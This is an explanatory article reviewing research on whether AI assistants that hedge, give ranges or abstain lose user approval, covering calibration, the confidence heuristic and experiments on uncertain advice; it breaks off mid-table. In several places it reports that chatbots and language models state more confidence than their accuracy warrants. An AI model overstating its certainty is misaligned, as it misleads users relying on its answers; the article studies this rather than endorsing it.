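# Do AI answers that express uncertainty lose user approval?

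## What a hedged answer is and what it means to lose approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot sometimes give wrong answers. They run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data and can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. Developers can influence how an assistant presents an answer that may be wrong. The assistant can state the answer flatly, open with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", add a warning or a confidence percentage, or decline to answer.

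Whether an assistant hedges affects both how well users decide and how much they like the assistant, and these effects may conflict. An assistant that admits doubt might protect users from its mistakes but lose them to a competitor that sounds surer. Developers have often ended up with products that rarely admit doubt. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as headline, publisher and date. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that ChatGPT got 67% wrong, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

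### One question, five answers

A hedged answer can differ only slightly from a confident one, as in the experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people yes-or-no medical questions and showed them answers from the July 2023 version of Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search assistant. One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone, a heart and blood-pressure drug, for treating acne. Copilot answered yes. The correct answer is no, although doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for acne.

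The table gives that answer in shortened form. Kim and colleagues wrote the two hedged versions. The percentage is an invented addition. The abstention uses the wording that Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed participants in a later experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

| Form | Wording | What the user gains | What the user lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | "Yes, spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." | A complete answer | Any sign of how far to trust it |
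| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems like spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." | The same answer and a sign of doubt in the assistant | The amount of doubt and the reason for it |
| Impersonal hedge | "There is uncertainty, but it seems like spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." | The same answer and a sign of doubt about the matter | The amount of doubt, and whether the evidence or the search fell short |
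| Percentage | "Yes, with 60% confidence." | An amount of doubt to compare with other answers | The reason, and any assurance that the number is right |
| Abstention | "I'm unable to answer that question." | Protection from a false answer | The answer, including anything useful in it |

A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of an answer while still giving one. Both hedged versions in the table give the same information about spironolactone, yet people read them differently. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% pointed to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title,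 so the pronoun seems to matter for claims of certainty too.

A caveat is a warning about the limits of an answer or the need to check it, and it can accompany a confident answer. Kim and colleagues told everyone who used their system, including those who saw only confident answers, that its responses might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help the user spot that the one about spironolactone is wrong.

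Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know. An assistant that refuses to give instructions for a weapon is instead following a rule, and users may judge that quite differently. Research does not always separate the two. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts both as abstention, along with expressions of uncertainty. It uses "partial abstention" for a reply that declines and then offers an answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, uses a second model as judge and lists "I am not sure" as an example of abstention in the judge's instructions. The same reply may therefore count as a hedged answer in one study and an abstention in another, so rates from the two are not comparable.

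### Calibration and discrimination

The value of a hedge depends on which answers it is attached to. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers at that confidence are correct. If a calibrated assistant states 75% confidence in a large number of answers, three quarters of them should be right (an example from Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p that the assistant uses.

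Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasting researchers also call it resolution (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). An assistant can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. The next table shows two invented assistants that answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right.

| Assistant | Signal on the answer | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
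|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | "70% sure" | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Selective | None | 70 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Selective | "I'm not sure, but…" | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated because it attaches 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of its answers are right. That number helps a user decide whether to use the assistant at all, but not which answers to check. A user with time to check 30 answers has to pick them at random and catches nine errors on average. The same user catches 20 errors by checking the 30 answers that the selective assistant hedged. If checking always turns up the truth, the user ends up with an average of 79 right answers from the constant assistant and 90 from the selective one, though the original answers were equally good.

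The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carried higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant assistant scores 0.5, the same as chance, while the selective one scores 0.76. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions and describe the separation as modest.

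Calibration is harder to judge for the selective assistant because it expresses confidence in words, and nobody can compare "I'm not sure" with a success rate until someone puts a number on the phrase. Suppose users take an unhedged answer to mean 95% and a hedged one to mean 60%. Both readings are too high, by about 9 and 27 points. Weighting each gap by the number of answers gives an average of 14.5 points, known as the expected calibration error. The AUC is still 0.76. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with zero discrimination contains no information about which answers are right. A developer could repair the selective assistant's calibration by relabelling its two signals as 86% and 33%, but relabelling could not give the constant assistant any discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy*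 notes that better discrimination usually requires changes to a model's architecture or training.

Users of real assistants see only the words of an answer, but researchers can also compute a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. According to Steyvers and Peters, this computed confidence is consistently better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than the confidence a model expresses in text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models that state their confidence are mostly overconfident. The hedges users see may therefore be less accurate than hedges based on the model's output probabilities would be.

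### What studies record as approval

Approval can mean any favourable response by users, from a good rating to a renewed subscription. Research and industry have at least seven ways to record it:

- Satisfaction, a rating given straight after an answer. Nahar and colleagues asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" on a five-point scale.
- Perceived competence, such as agreement that a system is "competent and effective in answering questions", an item that Kim and colleagues used.
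- Trust intention, a person's stated willingness to use or depend on a system. One of Kim and colleagues' four items reads "I would not hesitate to use the information AI system A supplied me".
- Reliance, which means acting on the system's answer. Kim and colleagues estimated it from how often a participant's final answer matched the system's.
- Choice between two assistants or advisers. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, used this measure in two of their studies.
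- Continued use, which a developer can read from its logs.
- Payment: whether people subscribe, renew or cancel.

Developers also collect preference data, records of which of two answers human raters preferred, and use them to train models.

Some of these measures are imperfect. Counting how often people's answers match the system's overstates reliance, since people sometimes reach the same conclusion unaided. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the group with no access to the system still matched its answers 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the group that saw confident answers. Nahar and colleagues asked people whether they intended to use the system in future, which is much weaker evidence of continued use than observing that they returned.

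The measures can also move in opposite directions within one experiment. When Kim and colleagues added first-person hedges to half of the answers, trust intention fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale and agreement with the system fell to 74.8%, but the share of participants' final answers that were correct rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Trust belief, a separate index covering the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, barely changed (3.90 and 3.86). Participants thought about equally well of the system but were less willing to rely on it, which is reasonable when a system keeps expressing doubt. Nahar and colleagues found that participants recognised hallucinations as less accurate than true answers but were still more satisfied with hallucinations than with abstentions. Satisfaction ratings probably depend partly on whether the system answered the question.

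A fall in reliance helps users when it reduces overreliance (acting on wrong answers) and hurts them when it increases underreliance (rejecting right ones). In Kim and colleagues' experiment, four of the system's eight answers were wrong. On those four questions, participants ended up correct 33.0% of the time after confident answers and 47.8% of the time in the group that saw first-person hedges. On the four questions the system got right, the figures were 88.5% and 90.2%. This breakdown was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that the agreement the system lost was mostly agreement with its errors. Someone who doubts the spironolactone answer and looks up the drug's approved uses is better off, but a developer who counted agreement as approval would record this as lost approval. Hedges can also do harm, because a user who threw out all 30 of the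 selective assistant's hedged answers without checking them would discard ten that were right.

### Three views of what hedging costs

The oldest worry is that hedged answers lose approval because users take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) makes a version of this claim about AI, that human users "prefer" more certain responses and that training on these preferences biases models toward such responses.

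Others hold that people accept uncertainty when it informs them but dislike advisers who seem not to know. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons found that people judged advisers who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities.

The third view is that people eventually favor calibrated advisers, because confidence helps an adviser only until the errors show. Ulmer and colleagues cite psychological research from 2007 onwards in which confident speakers lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged was more resilient.

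Each of these views fits different circumstances, depending largely on whether users learn which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues debriefed participants only after collecting their ratings, so a calibrated adviser had little chance to gain approval from having a rival's mistakes exposed. In ordinary use, someone given the wrong closing time for a shop finds out on arriving, but someone given a wrong date in medieval history may never find out.

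The views also differ over what people hear in a hedge. "I'm not sure" describes the adviser, whereas a range describes what is being estimated. A range may even help. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in all but one of a set of studies that people were at least directionally more likely to adopt an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval. But forecasts may be a favourable case, since everyone knows the future is uncertain. FDA approval is a matter of record, so doubt about it may sound more like ignorance.

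It also matters how often an assistant hedges and whether it hedges mainly on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues placed hedges on a random half of the answers, which let them compare hedged and unhedged versions of both right and wrong answers. The hedges were therefore no more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones. They still helped, presumably because users have good reason to doubt any given answer from a system that is wrong half the time. If an assistant were right 95 times in 100 and hedged mainly on the other five, users would have fewer hedges to tire of and more reason to heed each one.

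Hedging loses a developer money only if lower ratings lead to fewer visits or cancelled subscriptions. Kim and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Nahar and colleagues' about 17, which is too short to show whether that happens. Participants also gave up nothing by marking a system down on a five-point scale. Someone who finds a hedge irritating may still keep using the same assistant out of habit, or because the alternatives are no better.

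## The case that users reward confidence

People who take confidence as a sign of knowledge often have good reason to. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both would enjoy the better restaurant more, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than disagree and miss the meal. Ava will probably speak more firmly than Ben, and he does well to give way even if she never explains her preference.

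### When confidence is a good guide

Thomas and McFadyen set out this reasoning as a game-theoretic model in 1995 and named it the confidence heuristic. The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and that listeners give more weight to claims made with more confidence. According to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, a mathematical proof shows that people who behave this way end up believing the right answers. This slightly overstates the result, because the group follows the best information it has, but its best-informed member can still be wrong.

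An invented example shows why the rule works and how easily it fails. Suppose two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no question on which the listener has no view. One is 90% sure of yes and the other is 60% sure of no. If both are calibrated and have independent evidence, the first adviser's evidence favours yes by 9 to 1 and the second's favours no by 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 2/3 = 6, or 6 to 1 in favour of yes. That is a probability of about 86%, so the listener should side with the more confident adviser.

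If the second adviser learns nothing new but claims to be 95% sure the answer is no, a listener who believes both advisers calculates the odds of yes as 9 × 1/19, or about 0.47, which is a 32% chance. The listener switches to no, which still has just a 14% chance of being right.

The model therefore applies only where speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues contrast the two friends with a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last another five years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has an obvious reason to doubt the promise.

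An AI assistant falls between the friend and the dealer. Its developer wants users to get right answers but also wants them to come back, and a language model can write "definitely" as easily as "possibly". Models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence, so the first assumption fails. Users may still act as if it were true, because a chatbot lacks the dealer's visible motive to mislead.

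Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people confident, and confidence makes them persuasive, when they do share an interest. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. The partners could talk, and each one's pay depended on both partners' choices. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the suspect that the partner couldn't see. On most trials, one likeness was good and the other poor. (In a pilot study, people working alone chose the intended face 73% of the time from good likenesses and 7% from poor ones.) The results supported the heuristic, and the effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes.

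In a third experiment, the effect was about as strong when partners used instant messages as when they talked face to face. Wording alone can apparently convey enough confidence to persuade, which matters for chatbots because most of their answers are text. Partners with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think this may itself have been persuasive. A chatbot usually suggests an answer first even when its evidence is weak.

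The heuristic should matter most where people can't easily give reasons, such as why one face resembles another. When a question has a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes win others over by argument without sounding sure. An assistant that hedges but shows a convincing source might therefore lose less approval than one that hedges without a source. But confidence can dominate even then. Pulford and colleagues cite one study of such questions in which, of five factors, only confidence predicted whether people used advice.

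### Equally accurate advisers

An experiment has to hold accuracy constant to show that people reward confidence itself. Price and Stone (2004) did so in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, each of whom judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme one was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments.

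Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), issued before the journal article appeared, reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and made the same number of correct predictions. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Two advisers can be right equally often and still differ in quality, because forecasts of 70% and 95% both count as correct if the stock rises. In an invented example, each adviser calls 17 of the 24 stocks correctly, but the moderate one always states 70% confidence and the extreme one always states 95%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct call as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

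| Adviser | Stated confidence | Correct calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70% | 17 of 24 | 0.21 |
| Extreme | 95% | 17 of 24 | 0.27 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | None made | 0.25 |

By this measure, the extreme adviser does worse than someone who claims to know nothing. A client who buys the same amount of every stock an adviser expects to rise still does equally well with either adviser, but one who invests more when the adviser sounds more certain will lose heavily on the extreme adviser's seven mistakes.

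In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third, it also affected how many correct judgments they thought the adviser had made. Both impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred. This is the most troubling part of the result for developers who want their assistants to hedge honestly, because users might remember a cautious assistant as having been wrong more often than it was.

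People may also prefer confidence partly because it makes decisions easier. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite a suggestion by Keren and Teigen that people like extreme forecasts because they distinguish more sharply between the options. It is easier to decide what to do with a forecast of 95% than with one of 60%. Users might similarly dislike a hedged answer because it leaves them with a decision to make, even if they think no less of the assistant.

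The students were choosing between imaginary advisers, and a third of them did not prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were, if anything, more drawn to the extreme adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found something close to the opposite using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to allow certainty. Someone can enjoy thinking and still fall for the tempting answer, so the two experiments did not measure the same trait, but the newer result makes it unsafe to assume that every group of users rewards confidence.

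Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied, even if it was lower on average. An assistant might get the same benefit by hedging only some of its answers, but not by attaching the same warning to all of them.

### Advisers competing for customers

Price and Stone decided in advance what their advisers would say, but real advisers can respond to what sells. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), the advisers were participants trying to sell their advice. They competed with other sellers in one study, and each was paired with a customer in a second. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, more so when they competed, and overconfidence helped them sell. In a third study, competition still led to overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

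Two accounts from 2009 describe an experiment by Moore that appears to be part of the same work. Ariely (2009), in *We’re Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, explains that volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and earned money for correct answers. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who each divided 100% probability among ten-pound weight ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighboring range, while a bold one put 100% on a single range. Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges they applied to.

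*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, the Crossing Wall Street blog's copy of a *New Scientist* report, adds that there were eight rounds and that the more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Advice became more precise as the rounds went on but, according to Ariely, not more accurate.

A buyer who can see only percentages has little to go on, and 100% looks like the best offer. The most confident adviser makes the sale, so a cautious adviser who wants customers has to sound surer in the next round. The adviser can do this without knowing any more about the person in the photograph, by moving percentages from the neighbouring ranges into the favourite one and leaving the best guess unchanged. Rivals then face the same pressure to sound surer.

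A hypothetical market with two advisers shows what the buyer can lose. The better adviser's favourite range is right 70% of the time, and the weaker adviser's is right 50% of the time.

| Stage | Better adviser claims | Weaker adviser claims | Buyer chooses | Chance the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 70% | 50% | Better adviser | 70% |
| Weaker adviser exaggerates | 70% | 100% | Weaker adviser | 50% |
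| Both exaggerate | 100% | 100% | Either, at random | 60% |

Average stated confidence rises from 60% to 100%, but neither adviser knows more than at the start, and customers are worse off. The better adviser gains nothing by going back to an honest 70%, because every customer would then choose the rival.

This escalation did not happen when buyers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser, according to the *New Scientist* report. The journal article found that paired advisers were also overconfident, which is compatible with this, since an adviser may exaggerate somewhat to make any sale and more to beat a rival. The report also says that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but that their preference for confidence outweighed this. Moore accepted that following the most confident person often makes sense, because precision and expertise tend to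 go together. When asked what an honest scientific adviser should do, he said he wasn't sure he had a great answer.

Competition is probably the strongest reason to think that a developer loses users by hedging. If several assistants are about equally good and people can easily switch between them, the first to express doubt might lose users to the others, even if everyone would be better off with honest assistants. This could happen with sensible users and honest developers. A developer with no serious rival would have more freedom to hedge.

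The comparison with weight guessing has limits. Moore's buyers chose an adviser each round and could not see the advice before choosing. Someone using an assistant reads the whole answer, can judge its reasoning and may stay with the same product for months. These users have far more than confidence to judge by, including whether the assistant was useful last week.

### Xing's prediction about ChatGPT

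In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* (2025), as republished by Live Science, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would probably abandon ChatGPT rapidly if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He was responding to a paper in which OpenAI partly blamed hallucinations on tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. OpenAI proposed that models should answer only when their confidence passes a stated threshold, which Xing accepted would reduce hallucinations.

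Xing describes the 30% as a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's analysis of factual uncertainty in training data, but he shows no calculation. The closest figure in his article concerns birthdays. If 20% of notable people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model (one without further training, such as training on human feedback) should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. That is a minimum error rate for one kind of fact. To turn it into a share of all queries, Xing would need to know what people ask, and many requests, such as redrafting an email, have no single fact to get wrong. The share also depends on how confident the model must be before it answers. A model that answers only above 75% confidence, the example in his article, will decline more often than one that answers above 50%, so a developer can reduce refusals by accepting more errors.

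His claim that users would leave is a prediction, and he cites no experiment, survey or usage records from an AI assistant. The competition studies make the prediction more plausible, as does Nahar and colleagues' finding that people were more satisfied with hallucinations than with abstentions, but none of these studies measured whether anyone stopped using a product.

Users might also leave for reasons unrelated to the confidence heuristic. A model with a 75% confidence threshold withholds answers that have a 70% chance of being right, and many people would rather get such an answer and check it. Because Xing's scenario involves abstention, it provides little evidence about how users would react to an assistant that gives the same answer but states its uncertainty.

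The article's only observation of real users comes from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City, Utah, that Xing is involved in. The project's system flags uncertain measurements during bad weather or equipment calibration. Xing reports that people engage less with these displays than with confident readings, even when the confident readings later prove inaccurate. This evidence has an advantage over laboratory ratings because people were deciding whether to use something in ordinary life.

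But Xing gives no figures and doesn't define engagement. The flags appear under particular conditions, so bad weather could change how often people look at the display. Showing flagged and unflagged versions of the same readings to randomly chosen users would separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the weather. And people who look away from an uncertain reading may have no use for it but still trust the service.

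Xing considers computing costs a bigger obstacle than users' dislike of uncertainty. A model that estimates its own uncertainty has to evaluate several possible responses, and one that asks clarifying questions needs even more computation. He argues that the extra computation is worth paying for in chip design or medical diagnosis, where mistakes are expensive, but not in a consumer product that handles millions of queries a day for users who expect instant replies.

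Computing costs do rise for methods that generate several answers and compare them, since ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation to generate as one. But Xing gives no figure for the increase, and estimating confidence from a model's output probabilities adds little computation, though for long answers those probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. Computing costs would matter even if users preferred hedged answers, so they are not evidence that users reward confidence.

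### Whether the judge sees the outcome

Critics of the advice experiments can reply that confidence would win because the person judging an adviser often doesn't find out who was right. Sah and colleagues did find that when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or hard to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

The reply doesn't account for every experiment, though. Sah and colleagues describe Price and Stone's participants as favouring confident advice even when information about past accuracy counted against it, and Moore's buyers knew enough to avoid some advisers who had been wrong. Sah and colleagues suspect that results differ between experiments because some make it harder to compare confidence with accuracy. One mistake by a confident witness is easy to notice, but people have to track many forecasts to find out that an adviser who claims to be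 95% sure is right only 70% of the time. Few people keep such records of a chatbot's answers.

Confidence may also discourage people from checking an adviser's track record. When Sah and colleagues offered to sell participants data on an adviser's past performance, participants were less interested in buying it when the adviser was more confident. If users of AI assistants behave the same way, they will be least likely to check the answers that sound most certain, and a confident assistant's mistakes will often go unnoticed.

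## The case that people accept uncertainty when it informs them

The students in Price and Stone's study chose between two advisers who both gave probabilities, so their preference for the bolder one doesn't show how they would have treated an adviser who gave flat predictions, or one who simply admitted to being unsure. "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" and "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" both express doubt, but the listener learns how much only from the first. People may mark down an adviser who seems not to know without objecting to advice that states real uncertainty.

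### Predicting baseball and basketball games

Gaertig and Simmons tested this idea in the 11 studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. In six of them, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Each piece of advice supposedly came from a different person, according to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from betting markets.

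The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Some advisers opened with "I am not sure, but", while others just gave the prediction. Advisers stated the prediction as certain, as a probability or as a range, such as a total of 197 to 217 points. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

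| Wording | Rating compared with a confident, flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | About the same |
| A range of points | Not lower |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Not lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |

Most of these results fit the idea that people value information about uncertainty, but the result for "probably" does not. "The Cubs will probably win" means about the same as "The Cubs are more likely to win", yet only "probably" lowered ratings. Perhaps people hear "probably" as reluctance to commit to a prediction, and "more likely" as a description of the two teams. If so, ratings depend less on how much information a hedge gives than on whether it makes the adviser seem ignorant.

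In the last two studies, people chose between two advisers. When one gave flat predictions and the other gave approximate probabilities, 82.4% chose the adviser who gave probabilities if that was the second adviser, and 83.8% did if it was the first.

This is compatible with Price and Stone's result, though it looks like the opposite. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons found that people's preference for uncertain advice over flat advice was greater when the stated probability was higher. People may like being given a number and also prefer that number to be high. If so, a developer who replaced flat answers with honest percentages might gain approval but still lose users to a rival that gave higher percentages.

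### Following the advice

People can approve of an adviser and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured what people did with advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants first predicted an outcome, such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw a prediction from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, from a person. One group saw only a best guess of, say, 45 points. Another also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

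The interval made the adviser's number at least slightly more persuasive in all but one study, whether or not participants could see the adviser's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen lacks credibility, and that an interval helps people judge their own guesses. Someone who had guessed 70 points would see that 70 lies outside the range and might revise the guess.

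Most of the advice came from a statistical model, so these studies apply better to AI assistants than those with human advisers. But the interval had the same effect whether or not the advice was good. Adding an interval to a poor estimate can apparently make people more likely to adopt it, which would mean more overreliance on an AI assistant.

### Uncertain facts in the news

Gaertig and Simmons's advisers made predictions, but people also ask assistants about facts that somebody could in principle know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied uncertainty about such facts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

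In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only that figure. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Only the caveat lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

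The next table pools the results of the four online experiments. Each figure is the difference from the plain number, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Measure | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 65% chance that a random reader who saw the plain figure would trust it more than one who saw the caveat. For the range, the chance falls to 54%, where 50% would mean no difference. Both the caveat and the range reduced trust in the number more than trust in its source. This distinction matters to developers because a user who doubts one answer but still trusts the assistant has reason to come back.

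The caveat also made the same estimate seem twice as uncertain as the range did. The range extended only about 5% either side of the figure, while readers of the caveat, "somewhat higher or lower", had to imagine the size of the error. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment suggested that perceived uncertainty explained the fall in trust. A range may therefore reduce trust less than a caveat partly because it limits how much doubt people imagine.

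People responded much less to the amount of uncertainty than to its presence. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. They probably did not know what margin of error is normal for unemployment figures. An assistant's ranges might similarly make users feel informed without helping them tell a precise estimate from a rough one.

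The way uncertainty was presented affected trust even when the information was the same. In the third experiment, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some saw the range "between 17,000 and 215,000" after that figure, which barely changed their trust in it. Others saw "±99,000", and their trust fell by about half a point, roughly as much as with the verbal caveat. The ± format did not significantly reduce trust in the fourth experiment, so the drop may have been due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that every numerical format preserves trust. Putting the word "estimated" before a number did not reduce trust, because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

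The fourth experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,050 UK adults and a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union. People with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the figures less overall, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

In the field experiment in October 2019, BBC News showed readers one of three versions of a live article reporting that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, those who saw the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw "3.9%" alone (d = 0.19). Neither of the versions with "estimated" affected trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

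The participants were reading real news, but they had chosen to click on a survey link, and about three quarters were men and a similar share had a degree. The BBC did not publish the explicit caveat that had lowered trust online. The field experiment therefore supports the claim that giving a range reduces trust only slightly, but it did not test whether stating uncertainty without a range reduces it more.

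### Larger samples and null results

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people responsible for the number, while the caveat lowered trust in them by 0.12. These effects are small, and the gap between the two formats is narrower than in the earlier experiments.

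A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared estimates of current COVID-19 deaths with forecasts for the following week. Again, the caveat lowered trust in the number but the range did not, and these effects did not differ significantly between estimates and forecasts. Neither the caveat nor the range affected trust in the source. The study gives no sign that people tolerate uncertainty only about the future, though the comparison is imperfect because the figures were real and the forecast had a much wider range.

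Neither Kerr and colleagues nor van der Bles and colleagues ever found that expressing uncertainty raised trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite earlier work on medicine and climate change in which it made no difference, and another COVID-19 study in which a range of predicted deaths lowered general trust in scientists. A developer should expect a well-presented range to do little harm, but not count on the benefit that Gaertig and Simmons found with sports predictions.

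Small average effects can also hide people who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, describes studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It also describes small focus groups about breast cancer screening in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more education were more willing to accept it. An assistant with many millions of users would have a large number who react badly.

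### Weather forecasts and better decisions

People have more reason to welcome uncertainty when it helps them decide. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, measured both decisions and trust. *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, which reused their task, describes participants managing a virtual budget and deciding each night whether to pay for salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they lost money. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made more accurate decisions than those who saw only a predicted low temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

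The probability of freezing helps in deciding whether to salt a road. Suppose that salting costs $1,000 and an unsalted frozen road costs $5,000. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. Two nights may both have a predicted low of 34°F, just above freezing, but have chances of freezing on opposite sides of 20%.

| Night | Predicted low | Chance of freezing | Expected loss without salt | Best decision |
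|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled weather | 34°F | 10% | $500 | Don't salt |
| Changeable weather | 34°F | 30% | $1,500 | Salt |

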